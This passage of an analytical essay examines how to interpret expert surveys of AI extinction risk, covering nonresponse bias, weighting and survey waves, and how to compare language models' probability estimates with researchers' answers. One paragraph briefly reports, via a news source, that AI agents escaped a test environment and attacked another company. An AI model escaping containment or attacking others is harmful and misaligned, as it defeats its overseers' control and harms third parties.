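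AI Impacts' last and best reply is that the median was still 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of very advanced AI. People who have thought little about a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey because it alarms them. Committed activists can't explain the result either. Even if all of the 10.3% who had thought about the subject "a great deal" were worried, leaving them out would lower the worried share only from 47% to about 41%.

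That still doesn't show that the people who had thought little about the subject resemble the people who declined. Some who declined, like Dietterich, know the subject well and think the danger is exaggerated, and their views are still missing after the most interested respondents are left out. People who have thought little about the subject may also be more willing to answer an email about AI's future if they feel vaguely uneasy about it. In the Harvard audience, familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the talk. The newcomers were about as worried as everyone else, though unlike ESPAI's invitees they knew what the event was about when they came.

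The median can also miss differences between groups because so many people answer 5% or 10%. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%.

AI Impacts accepts that some people decline because of their opinions. It knows of a few, and a tiny informal poll suggested that they could be about 10% of non-respondents, although AI Impacts doubts the figure is that high. In 2024, 10% of non-respondents would have been about 9% of everyone invited. If everyone who declined because of their opinions was unworried and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the true share of worried experts would be 46%, compared with the 51% the survey found. AI Impacts is right to call such an effect small, but it would bring the share below half.

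### How much selection would change the result

The 51% figure comes from the 2024 wave. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts pooled the 1,489 answers to its three extinction questions, and that 51% of them were 10% or more. We can work out what the true share would be if worried researchers were more likely than others to answer.

Suppose 51 of 100 respondents are worried about AI risk and 49 are not. If worried experts are twice as likely to respond, each worried respondent represents half as many invited experts as each unworried one. The 51 then count as 25.5, so the share of worried experts among everyone invited is 25.5 ÷ (25.5 + 49), or about 34%.

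The same method works for any ratio. If worried people answer *k* times as readily as others, and a share *s* of respondents are worried, then the true share is:

(*s*/*k*) ÷ (*s*/*k* + 1 − *s*)

With *s* = 0.51 and an overall response rate of 10%, this gives:

| How readily worried people answer, relative to others | Response rate, worried | Response rate, others | True worried share |
|---|---|---|---|
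| Equally | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| 1.04 times | 10.2% | 9.8% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 12.5% | 8.3% | 41% |
| 2 times | 14.9% | 7.5% | 34% |
| 3 times | 19.8% | 6.6% | 26% |

The second row shows that a small difference in willingness to answer is enough to remove the majority. The true share is exactly half if worried researchers were 51/49, or about 1.04, times as likely to answer as the others, and it is below half at any higher ratio. Nobody could rule out a difference that small, so the survey doesn't establish that most AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more. Chance alone also leaves the question open, since with 1,489 answers the 95% interval around 51% runs from about 48.5% to 53.5%.

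Selection could also work in the other direction. If unworried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to answer as worried ones, the true share would be 61%.

These ratios affect how we interpret a model's answer. Taken at face value, the 2024 results imply that a model answering 10% gives a higher figure than 49% of researchers. If worried researchers were 1.5 times as likely to respond as others, the model's figure would be higher than that of 59% of researchers, and if they were twice as likely, 66%. That would move the model from the middle of the ranking to the upper part, though even in the last case a third of researchers would give an answer at least as high.

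The conclusion is less sensitive to nonresponse for higher answers. In the survey, 26% of respondents gave an answer of 25% or more. If experts whose answer was 10% or more were twice as likely to respond as the rest, the share among all experts would be about 17%. In both cases, a model that answers 25% ranks well above the median expert.

Nobody knows the actual ratio, but some values are more plausible than others. In the forum discussion, one person replying to the critic considered a ratio of three, which would reduce a worried share of 40% to about 20% (18% by the formula above). They thought even a ratio of two would be surprisingly large, because people were responding to an email about "progress in AI". The largest ratio of response rates between demographic groups was around 1.5, and a view on extinction should affect the decision to respond less than having an industry job and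 no spare time.

That argument makes 1.5 a reasonable working limit for the 2023 ratio. The 2024 ratio could be higher, because more people knew the survey by then and fewer of them answered. An evaluator who uses the 2024 distribution should therefore check whether a finding still holds at a ratio of 2. The finding that a model's answer of 10% lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles still holds, but the finding that the model agrees with the median researcher may not.

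### With no assumptions at all

Readers who reject any guess about the researchers who did not answer can learn very little from the survey. Of every 1,000 people invited in 2024, about 100 answered, and 51 of those were worried. The true share would be about 5% (51 in 1,000) if none of the other 900 were worried, and about 95% (951 in 1,000) if all of them were.

The distance between these limits always equals the share of people who didn't answer, here 90 percentage points. The limits are almost as far apart for the general extinction question in the 2023 survey, at 7% and 92%. Even with a 60% response rate, a finding of 51% would be compatible with any true share from 31% to 71%. When fewer than half of the people answer, the median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on what the others would have said.

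The limits of 5% and 95% are extreme cases that nobody believes. The lower limit requires that none of the roughly 17,800 researchers who didn't reply would have answered 10% or more, although half of those who replied did. But the limits show that a headline figure is precise only if the researchers who didn't reply resemble those who did. Under that assumption, the sample size narrows the range from 90 points to five.

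### Weighting the answers

Pollsters often deal with non-response by weighting, which means counting each answer from groups with lower response rates more heavily. Suppose people in industry are 30% of those invited but only 20% of respondents. Each of their answers would count 1.5 times (30/20), and each of the others 0.875 times (70/80). If 40% of the industry respondents and 50% of the rest are worried, weighting changes the overall share from 48% to 47%. The correction is small because the two groups' opinions don't differ much.

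It can be much larger when interest in the subject affects who responds, as an early survey shows. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, asked four groups about the long-run impact of machines that could do most human jobs. These are the response rates and the mean probabilities given to an "extremely bad" outcome, meaning an existential catastrophe:

| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability |
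|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 10% | 6% |

The groups with the highest response rates also gave the highest estimates. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the conferences in the first two rows, so the people invited from them knew who was running the survey. The Greek association made up 46% of the people invited but only 15% of those who answered. The published mean for all respondents is 18%, but weighting each group by the number invited lowers it to about 12%.

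This correction still assumes that the 26 Greek researchers who answered had the same views as the 224 who didn't. It can fix the balance between groups, but not selection within a group. Weighting also requires a trait known for both respondents and non-respondents. How much people have thought about AI risk would be a natural choice for ESPAI, since it is linked to their estimates, but AI Impacts knows it only for the people who answered.

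Weighting also can't replace the answers of people who were never invited, such as staff at the leading AI companies who don't publish at the six venues. Giving extra weight to the company researchers who do publish would treat them as representative of colleagues whose work is secret and who may see the risks differently.

Interviews with company staff don't make up for the missing survey answers. In 2026 the non-profit Palisade Research released conversations with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that two of them, Geoffrey Irving and Neel Nanda, put the chance of human extinction at about 50% and at 10% or more, respectively. Palisade acknowledges that the group isn't representative. It approached people through its own contacts,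 those who agreed were mainly people with something to say, and safety teams are overrepresented. So we don't know whether including more company staff in ESPAI would raise or lower its estimates.

### Asking the people who did not answer

The direct way to learn what non-respondents think is to ask them again. Müller and Bostrom tried this because they feared that people who considered human-level AI unlikely, or a confused idea, would ignore their questionnaire. Some clearly did, including Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and well-known critic of AI, who told them, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire."

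Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most-cited authors, and pressed them by email to answer. Three did, and Müller and Bostrom compared their forecasts of when human-level AI would arrive with those of their groups. The two from the most-cited group expected it earlier than their group's mean and median. The one from the philosophy conference expected it earlier than the mean but later than the median. Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, though they noted that the sample was too small for a confident judgement.

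The attempt provides even weaker evidence about non-response bias in estimates of risk, because the comparison covered only dates. Also, 25 of the 28 still didn't answer, and people who reply after a personal email may be more like the original respondents than like those who never do.

A larger follow-up could be worth the effort. Suppose AI Impacts picked 300 of its non-respondents at random, asked them only the general extinction question, and persuaded 210 (70%) to answer, and that 40% of those 210 were worried. Respondents to the main survey would contribute 5 percentage points to the worried share, as before, and the follow-up answers would add about 25 (0.9 × 0.7 × 40%). The views of the remaining 27% of invited researchers would still be unknown. The true share would then lie between about 30% and 57%, give or take sampling error, whereas the main survey alone allows anything from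 5% to 95%.

Getting 70% of them to answer would be difficult. Asking a single question should help, because it takes much less time than the full survey. But if only three in 28 answered, as in Müller and Bostrom's attempt, the range would still be about 80 points wide.

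## Choosing the survey wave

The AI Impacts survey has had four waves, and the choice between the last two can change the result of a comparison. A model's answer of 10% is double the October 2023 median but equal to the December 2024 median. But if we compare means, the newer wave widens the gap. The mean answer of Kauk's models, 10.2%, is 6 percentage points below the researchers' mean in 2023 and 8 points below it in 2024.

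Kauk's finding that models agree with each other far more than researchers do still holds with a different survey wave. The middle 90% of his models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. For December 2024, Richard Hanania, who writes a newsletter on politics, gives the researchers' 25th and 75th percentiles as 1% and 25%. The middle half of the researchers' answers therefore covered a wider range than the middle 90% of the models' answers.

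### The four waves

The 2024 figures and the years in the last column come from Portfolio's press report, so anyone building a distribution should check them against AI Impacts' own paper. The six venues are NeurIPS, ICML and the four that AI Impacts added in 2023.

| Wave | Fieldwork | Authors from | Respondents | First results | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
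| 2016 | 2016 | NeurIPS, ICML | 352 | 2017 | 2061 |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | NeurIPS, ICML | 738 | August 2022 | 2059 |
| 2023 | October 2023 | Six venues | 2,778 | January 2024 | 2047 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | Six venues | 1,580 | September 2026 | 2042 |

Respondents in 2016 expected to wait 45 years for high-level machine intelligence, and those in 2024 expected to wait 18. Small differences between the forecast dates mean little. When AI Impacts published the 2023 results, it put the shift between 2016 and 2022 at about one year, but the shift is two years in Portfolio's figures. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts have to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgement.

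The median answers on extinction and similar outcomes follow, with means in brackets where AI Impacts' FAQ, Grace and colleagues or Portfolio give them. The pooled figures for 2023 are calculated from the three separate questions.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall impact: "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% (9%) | – |
| General | not in survey | 5% | 5% (16.2%) | 10% (18.3%) |
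| Control | not in survey | 10% | 10% (19.4%) | – |
| 100-year | not in survey | not in survey | 5% (14.4%) | – |
| Last three pooled | – | – | 5% (16.6%) | 10% (18.2%) |

Only the question about overall impact goes back to 2016. Its median for "extremely bad" was 5% in each of the first three waves, which AI Impacts takes as a sign that opinion was fairly steady. But the median for "extremely good" fell from 20% in 2016 (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) to 10% by 2023, while the median for "on balance bad" rose from 10% to 15%. The share of people who gave "extremely bad" at least a 10% chance also fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023.

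Press reports of different waves are easy to compare wrongly. The news site IFLScience reported the 2023 survey's 5% medians as means. A reader who compared that figure with the 2024 mean of 18.3% would think that the researchers' average estimate had more than tripled, when it had risen by about an eighth.

### How a small shift can double a median

On the general question, the median doubled between 2023 and 2024 while the mean rose by only 2.1 points. This can happen because so many people answer exactly 5% or exactly 10%. Suppose 100 researchers answer a survey twice, and the only change is that four of them move from 5% to 10%:

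| Answer | First survey | Second survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 people | 30 people |
| 5% | 23 people | 19 people |
| 10% | 22 people | 26 people |
| 50% | 25 people | 25 people |
| **Median** | 5% | 10% |
| **Mean** | 16.15% | 16.35% |
| **Share answering 10% or more** | 47% | 51% |

The 50th and 51st people in the ranking both answered 5% in the first survey and 10% in the second. Nobody else changed their answer, and the mean barely moved.

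In the 2023 survey, about 700 of the 1,321 respondents answered less than 10%, so the median, which is the 661st-lowest answer, was also below 10%. If some 40 of those people had answered 10% instead of 5%, the median would have risen to 10%, while the mean would have risen by only 0.15 percentage points.

The actual mean rose by far more than that, so a few people moving from 5% to 10% can't fully explain the increase. The 2024 sample must also have contained more high answers, or higher ones. Such a change can leave the median exactly where it was. If all 22 people who answered 10% in the example's first survey had answered 20% instead, the mean would have risen by 2.2 points and the median would have stayed at 5%.

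The share of people answering 10% or more is steadier than the median, because it changes in proportion to the number of people who cross that threshold. With the three extinction questions pooled in both years, it rose from about 47% in 2023 to 51% in 2024, which describes the change better than "the median doubled". But the share doesn't reflect changes in answers that stay on one side of the threshold. Evaluators can reduce this problem by using several thresholds, such as 1%, 10%, 25% and 50%, and choosing them before looking at the results.

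### What could have caused the change

Chance probably doesn't explain the rise in the share. With 2,637 answers in 2023 and 1,489 in 2024, chance differences in who answered would typically change the share by about 1.6 points, and it rose by about 4. The 95% interval for the rise is roughly 1 to 7 points. The rise in the mean is less certain. If half of the 1,489 people got the general question, as in 2023, and their answers varied as much as before, chance alone would produce a difference of 2.1 points or more about one time in twenty.

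A change of wording is also unlikely to be the cause. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes nearly all of its questions as identical to those of 2016, and AI Impacts kept them nearly identical again in 2023.

The doubled median appeared a year before the survey expanded from two venues to six, so the expansion can't explain it. The expansion might have contributed to the ten-point fall on "extremely bad" outcomes between 2022 and 2023, but AI Impacts found that authors from the old and new venues gave similar answers. The higher dropout rate in 2022 may also have contributed to the fall.

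New people enter the field every year, so opinion among authors can shift without anyone changing their mind. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) gives an idea of how young the field is. Of 1,414 people who had reviewed papers for the 2026 ICML conference or overseen the reviewing, 36% had no PhD and another 18% had received one since 2024. They belong to much the same community as the people AI Impacts surveyed, though the two samples are different.

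Over the fourteen months between the last two waves, however, newcomers would have to answer quite differently from everyone else to explain the rise. Authors count as worried here if they answer 10% or more. If a fifth of the authors in 2024 were new and 47% of the others were worried, then 67% of the newcomers would have to be worried to bring the total to 51%. If half were new, 55% would be enough. AI Impacts could test this by comparing answers by time in the field.

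The fall in the response rate from 15% to 10% is harder to dismiss. If researchers' opinions stayed the same, the worried ones would only have to become about a fifth more willing to answer, relative to the others, to raise their share of the answers from 47% to 51%. The survey was better known by 2024, which could have attracted some people and put others off.

AI Impacts has some evidence that recognition matters little. In 2022, Katja Grace sent invitations under different logos and affiliations, including Oxford's and MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates. She says this was not a careful experiment, because she changed other parts of the invitation at the same time. In the 2024 wave, four people mentioned her by name in their written comments, and two of them said they were familiar with her. But the comments don't include anyone who recognised her name and deleted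 the email.

The remaining possibility is that researchers changed their minds. Other answers from 2024 fit this explanation. Portfolio reports that the share who would be most optimistic if AI developed "much slower" rose from 5% to 9%, though support for more safety research rose only from 70% to 72%. But a sample with more worried people would show the same pattern even if nobody had changed their mind.

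Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved twelve years closer, yet fewer respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance. These earlier waves therefore don't support the simple explanation that researchers became more worried because they came to expect powerful AI sooner.

### Why new samples cannot show who changed their mind

AI Impacts draws a fresh sample for each wave, so it can compare groups but can't follow individuals. A rise from 47 worried people in a hundred to 51 might mean that four people became worried, that 20 became worried and 16 stopped worrying, or that nobody changed their mind and the second sample happened to include more worried people. More waves of the same kind would show the trend more clearly, but not which of these explained it.

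A panel such as LEAP can distinguish changes in opinion from changes in who responds, because it questions the same people each time. However, LEAP's questions differ from ESPAI's. The people who leave a panel may also differ from those who stay, and repeated questioning may lead members to think harder about the subject.

AI Impacts could build a small panel by linking the answers of people who took part in two waves, but it would need many such people to detect a change in overall concern. Suppose 300 people had answered both times, and 45 had moved up past the 10% line while 33 had moved down past it. The share above the line would have risen by four percentage points, but if those 78 people had been equally likely to move either way, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. A linked sample of this size could show how often researchers change their minds,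 but it couldn't establish that they had become more worried overall.

### The age of the answers

AI Impacts published the first 2022 results as the fieldwork was ending or just after, the 2023 results about three months after collecting the answers, and the 2024 results after 21 months. When Kauk queried his models in November 2026, the newest available survey answers were 23 months old, and the ones he used were three years old. Half of his models had come out since 5 March 2026.

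In between, according to SMARTmania, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both backed a slower pace of development in September. Then, on 5 November, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a report on Anthropic. It concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic had redacted the most important evidence.

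These events probably changed some researchers' estimates, but nobody has measured by how much. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that warnings became much more urgent in autumn 2026, and that some former sceptics partly changed their position. Most of the people it describes belong to a small community that already feared AI takeover, so their alarm is weak evidence about the views of the thousands of machine-learning authors whom AI Impacts surveys.

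A newer poll can't fill the gap. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey of 103 AI researchers that the news site Cybernews ran in the first days of October 2026. Of those researchers, 9.7% expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be extremely negative. That figure isn't comparable to ESPAI's 2023 mean of 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes, because it is the share of people who picked one option from a list, while ESPAI's is an average of probabilities. A researcher who thinks a good outcome is most likely but gives extinction a 10% chance would contribute to ESPAI's figure but not to the Cybernews one. With 103 respondents, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 17%.

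Even fast surveys can fall behind events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a LEAP round that opened on 20 April 2026 and asked how long a software task AI models could complete by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the round was still open, METR added Anthropic's Mythos model to the relevant benchmark. Respondents in April and mid-May may therefore have had different information.

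A model's release date doesn't show which of these events its answers could reflect. Kauk's models had no web access, so their answers could reflect the July attack only if their training text ran past July. A model released in October 2026 with training text that ended in 2025 would have less information about 2026 than a researcher surveyed that spring.

### Which wave to use

The latest wave is the natural choice for claiming that a model's answer is typical of researchers, because it is closest to what researchers think now. But its lower response rate leaves more room for bias, and fewer people may have answered the relevant question. If AI Impacts divided the extinction questions as it did in 2023, about 745 people answered the general one, compared with 1,321 that year. The claim should also include the survey's date, as in "typical of published AI researchers in December 2024," which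 the survey can support.

The wave nearest the end of a model's training suits a different purpose, testing whether the model reflects expert opinion at the time of its most recent training text. A model whose text ends in late 2023 would be compared with the 2023 wave, regardless of its release date. But training text goes back many years, so the model may have absorbed older opinions too. A study of many models would also need several standards. Two models could both answer 10%, but one would be compared with a median of 5% and the other with a median of 10%.

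If models followed expert opinion as it changed, newer models would give higher estimates. Kauk found no clear sign of this, but his data don't rule it out. He measured the change in odds, which are the probability that the disaster happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. The models' odds were 6% higher for each later year of release, with a 95% interval from 8% lower to 22% higher. The odds implied by the researchers' mean rose by about 13% a year between 2023 and 2024, which is well inside that interval.

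Evaluators can also choose models to fit the survey. Comparing the survey answers from December 2024 with models released around that month removes most of the gap in time, but leaves the newest systems untested.

Reporting all the waves avoids having to pick one. A model that answers 10% gives a higher probability than 53% of the researchers who answered the general question in 2023, and than 49% of those who answered any of the three extinction questions in 2024. Separate figures are more useful than a merged distribution, which would give the 2023 wave the most weight simply because it had the most respondents. If researchers have grown more worried since 2024, their median or mean today could lie outside the range between waves, so that range is not a margin of error for the present.

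Extrapolating the trend to the model's release date is the least reliable choice, because the result depends on the method. Extending the change between 2023 and 2024 to November 2026 would put the mean at about 22%. The median would be 18% if it kept rising by five points every fourteen months, and 31% if it kept doubling. If we instead extrapolate the share of respondents answering 10% or more, it would reach about 58%, and the median would probably still be 10%.

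Extrapolating from earlier waves would also have failed in the past. The expected date of high-level machine intelligence hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, so extrapolation would have predicted about 2059 for the 2023 wave, but the result was 2047. Assuming the date would move twelve years earlier again would have predicted 2035 for the 2024 wave, seven years before the 2042 that respondents expected.

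A safer way to allow for the lag is to ask how far opinion must have moved since the fieldwork to overturn a finding. In December 2024, a model's answer of 10% was within the middle half of researchers' answers. For it to fall below that range, more than 75% of researchers would now have to answer above 10%. That would require the share answering 10% or more to have risen by at least 24 points in under two years, after rising by about 4 points in the previous fourteen months. The finding that a 10% answer equals the median is more fragile, since it fails if more than half of researchers now answer above 10%.

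## Putting the survey question to a model

Researchers answer ESPAI's general extinction question once, towards the end of a questionnaire about AI. An evaluator can put the question to a language model hundreds of times in an afternoon and add instructions that can change the answer. Kauk's study of November 2026 is a careful attempt at this, though parts of it remain open to doubt.

### How Kauk asked 241 models

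Kauk used OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to models from many developers. He chose general-purpose models and left out those built for narrower jobs such as coding, role-play or translation. The 241 models he analysed come from 33 developers. He gave each model the general question word for word and asked for a probability between 0 and 1, a 90% confidence range for that probability, the most likely cause of the disaster, and an explanation of up to 150 words. The models had no web access and no other instructions.

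Many models can write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often choose how much reasoning a model writes. Kauk queried every model at each reasoning setting it offered and repeated every query five times. The 3,330 queries cost about $35 in total.

He then averaged each model's five answers. At the default settings, the models' median was 10.0% and their mean was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, compared with 23.0 for the researchers who answered the same question in 2023.

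More expensive models gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the estimate rose from 7.0% at $0.03 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) to 13.2% at $16. Kauk treats price as a rough stand-in for capability. Whatever the cause, an evaluator who tests only cheap models will report lower estimates than one who tests the most expensive.

More reasoning barely changed the models' estimates, but the upper end of their 90% ranges was 2.7 points higher at maximum reasoning than at medium. Models from Chinese developers gave somewhat higher estimates than those from American developers, but a joint test of all the regions in the study fell just short of statistical significance.

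### How far to trust a single answer

Kauk reports a reliability of 0.54 for a single answer. This means that about 54% of the variation in single answers came from lasting differences between models or their settings, and the rest from models answering differently each time. Averaging several answers cancels some of the second kind of variation. If the reliability of one answer is *r*, the reliability of the average of five is:

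5*r* / (1 + 4*r*) = 2.70 / 3.16 ≈ 0.85

Kauk gives this figure for his averages. A reliability of 0.85 is good enough for comparing models with each other, but 0.54 is not.

Averaging also makes the models' answers look slightly closer together than they would in a like-for-like comparison, because each researcher answered only once. Lasting differences between models account for 85% of the variance of the averages, which is 0.85 × 4.6², or about 18. They account for only 54% of the variance of single answers, so that variance is about 18 / 0.54, or 33, and the standard deviation is about 5.8 points. The researchers' answers would therefore still be about four times as spread out as single answers from the models. This estimate is rough, since Kauk calculated reliability across all reasoning settings and the 4.6 points only at the default ones.

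The same figures imply that a model's answers typically vary by about 4 percentage points from one run to the next. A model that answers 10% on one run could easily answer 6% or 14% on another, so a number reported from a single run depends a good deal on chance.

Evaluators should keep the individual answers as well as the averages. If a model answers 5% twice and 10% three times, its average is 8%, a figure that hardly any researcher gave.

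### What the study leaves open

Kauk names several limits. He used one prompt, in English, through one interface, with each provider's default settings. We can't tell from his data whether the models would also give 10% in Chinese or if the question were worded differently. His human baseline is the 2023 wave, although the 2024 results had come out two months before he queried the models.

Another limit is that only the question is copied exactly from ESPAI. The rest of the message lists four possible causes of the disaster, with examples such as engineered pathogens and AI systems that hide the fact that nobody controls them. A model processes the whole message before it writes its number, so this list may affect the estimate. Researchers gave higher answers when the question named loss of control as the cause, and a page of vivid examples could have a similar effect on models. Kauk randomized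 the order of the causes so that none would benefit from its position, but every model was given all four.

The models also wrote probabilities between 0 and 1, while the researchers gave percentages. This is a much smaller change than the switch to "1 in X" that drastically lowered the college graduates' estimates, but nobody has shown that it makes no difference. An evaluator could easily check both points by asking the same models for a percentage, with and without the list of causes.

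### A model's own answer and its guess about experts

Kauk's data contain repeated answers from single models and answers from many different models. An evaluator can also ask a model to guess how the experts answered. Only this guess is a direct attempt to reproduce the distribution of the experts' answers.

Suppose we ask one researcher the general question on five different days and she answers 10% every time. We wouldn't expect her answers to cover the range from 0% to 70% that her colleagues gave, because she is giving her own single estimate each time. To find out whether she understands how divided her field is, we have to ask her what her colleagues think. She might reply that half of them would say 5% or less and a few would say 70% or more, and we could check that against the survey.

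Five answers of 10% from one model show that its estimate is stable, and similar answers from 241 models show that the models agree with each other. Neither result shows whether any model could describe the disagreement among researchers, because Kauk didn't ask them to.

Models often describe a group's opinions better than they imitate its members. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, tested this with three openly available models on the World Values Survey, which covers 66 countries and regions. They asked each model to answer as a typical member of a country and recorded the probability it gave to each answer letter. They also asked it to write the percentage of people in that country who would choose each answer. The written percentages were closer to the country's real answers, scoring between 0.84 and 0.88 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, while the letter probabilities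 scored between 0.77 and 0.80. The letter probabilities were too concentrated on a few answers. The two methods gave different most likely answers on 37% of the questions.

In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) found a larger gap on questions where people tick every option that applies. He had models play up to 500 survey respondents, each described by four traits such as age and education. He also asked the same models, in one prompt, what share of the population would tick each option. The estimates from simulated respondents were off by 12.4 percentage points on average, and the direct estimates by 6.3. With two of the three models he tested on a German survey, no simulated German named immigration as an important issue, though 23% of real Germans did. Doudkin's results count against the usual way of validating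 simulated panels, which is more notable because he discloses a commercial interest in them.

An evaluator who wants a model's estimate of the ESPAI distribution should therefore ask for it explicitly. The prompt could describe the survey and its respondents, quote the question, and ask what percentage of respondents answered below 1%, from 1% to below 5%, exactly 5%, above 5% but below 10%, exactly 10%, and so on. Separate categories for 5% and 10% matter because so many researchers chose those numbers.

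A model can also match a group's opinions by luck. In Liu and colleagues' study, one model's written percentages matched the opinions of Mongolians better than those of people in 64 of the other 65 places, although its training text contained almost no Mongolian. Opinion in Mongolia was close to evenly divided among the available answers, so a model that spread its percentages widely would match it without knowing anything about the country. The general extinction question is harder to match this way because the researchers' answers are so lopsided.

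A model's guess at the experts' answers also doesn't show whether its own answer would match theirs. A model could correctly report that the researchers' median was 5% and still give 10% as its own estimate.

### Consistent answers and confident ones

The spread of a model's answers across runs depends partly on temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At a temperature of zero, a model gives nearly the same reply every time. Lowering the temperature makes the answers more consistent but no better supported, so a model that answers 10% in every run may seem more certain than it is.

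Suppose one model answers 10% in all five runs, each time with a 90% range of 1% to 50%. Another answers 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%, each time with a range only two points wide. The first model's answers are more consistent, even though its ranges express more uncertainty. Kauk found a similar pattern when he compared older and newer models. The standard deviation was 5.5 points among models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 points among those released on or after that date, so the newer models agreed more closely. But the upper ends of their ranges were higher, which suggests that they expressed more uncertainty.

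A model can also answer more consistently when it has seen the text in training. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a model trained on a test's contents tends to concentrate its answers on what it saw. Very consistent answers to a well-known survey question may therefore be a sign of memorization.

Consistency also doesn't show that an answer is correct. In *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) asked six models to reproduce a survey of 20 cybersecurity practitioners, running each model ten times. Each model's ten versions were almost identical. They had roughly the right shape, but for most of the models the percentages were far from the practitioners' answers, especially for options that few practitioners chose. Newer models may do better, since those tested included GPT-4 and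 two small versions of Llama, which are old by now.

The range a model gives is a more direct measure of its confidence, but it may also be misleading. The model may have learned what a modest answer about AI risk usually looks like, and nobody can check the ranges against outcomes.

### Choices that change the answers

Researchers were comparing language models' answers with opinion polls well before anyone applied the method to questions about extinction. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues used questions from American polls, and Esin Durmus and colleagues used questions from international surveys the same year. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then questioned what such comparisons measure. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) that the early studies found models' opinions were closer to those of some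 groups than others, but that the answers also changed with the order and labels of the options. Later research has found more ways evaluators can unintentionally change the results.

Small additions to a prompt can change a model's answer even when the question stays the same. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) cites earlier research in which an instruction to "take a clear stance" changed the options that models chose. On AI risk, such an instruction might move a model's answer up or down from 10%. An instruction to be balanced and careful isn't neutral either. The fairest starting point is the text that the human respondents saw, with as little as possible added.

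**Order of options.** The general extinction question has no options to put in order, but many other ESPAI questions do. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for half of a small model's answers, the model's average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. That would be 0.8 of a step on a five-point question, such as how much society should prioritise AI safety research, from "much less" to "much more". The paper suggests that the model's small size may be part of the reason. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also found order effects in every model it tested on four-option questions. The usual remedy is to reverse the scale half the time and combine the results.

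**Fixed or free answers.** *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) had a model play survey respondents and give numbers between 0 and 100. Its answers clustered more when it could choose only multiples of ten than when it could write any number. This matters for AI risk because a model limited to multiples of ten could never give the researchers' median of 5%. Evaluators who use multiple-choice questions can either read the probabilities of the answer letters or let the model write a full reply. *Survey Response Generation* cites evidence that the most probable letter often differs from the answer the model gives when it writes freely.

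In an ordinary conversation, a model may refuse to estimate the risk, saying that nobody can put a number on it. Kauk told his models to reply only in a fixed format that included a number. Of the 3,330 queries, 110 produced no valid answer, and 70 of those were technical failures. Refusals therefore made up at most about 1% of the queries, too few to change the results much. But the models might have refused more often without that instruction, so the study can't show how often users would get a number. If a model does refuse often, an evaluator should report how often, as a survey reports its response rate, because the runs in which the model answers may differ from those in which it doesn't.

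**Assigned roles.** Asking a model to answer "as an AI safety researcher" may produce a caricature of the group, and it doesn't reveal the model's own view. Chen and colleagues had four models answer as Americans with particular traits. Political views explained only about 1.5% of the variation in real people's confidence in banks, but as much as 67% in the models' answers. More capable models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one. If the same thing happens with AI researchers, a model playing safety researchers and then academics would make the two groups look much further apart than they are and hide the disagreement within each. Evaluators should instead ask the model to estimate safety researchers' answers, as described above, or leave the role out if they want the model's own estimate.

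**Language.** Durmus and colleagues found that translating a question didn't reliably make a model's answers more like those of people who speak that language. Changing the language can still change the answer, and the translation can also change the question's meaning. "Disempowerment" is vague in English, and a translator would have to choose a word that may be stronger or weaker. Testing whether 10% holds across languages would require several independent translations into each language, so that an odd word choice isn't mistaken for a difference between languages.

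The amount of reasoning seems to matter less for the estimate itself. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* reports smaller effects from reasoning than from answer format, which fits Kauk's results. But in *Beyond Averages* (2026), models reproduced the choices of Korean shoppers buying instant noodles less well when the prompt told them to reason explicitly.

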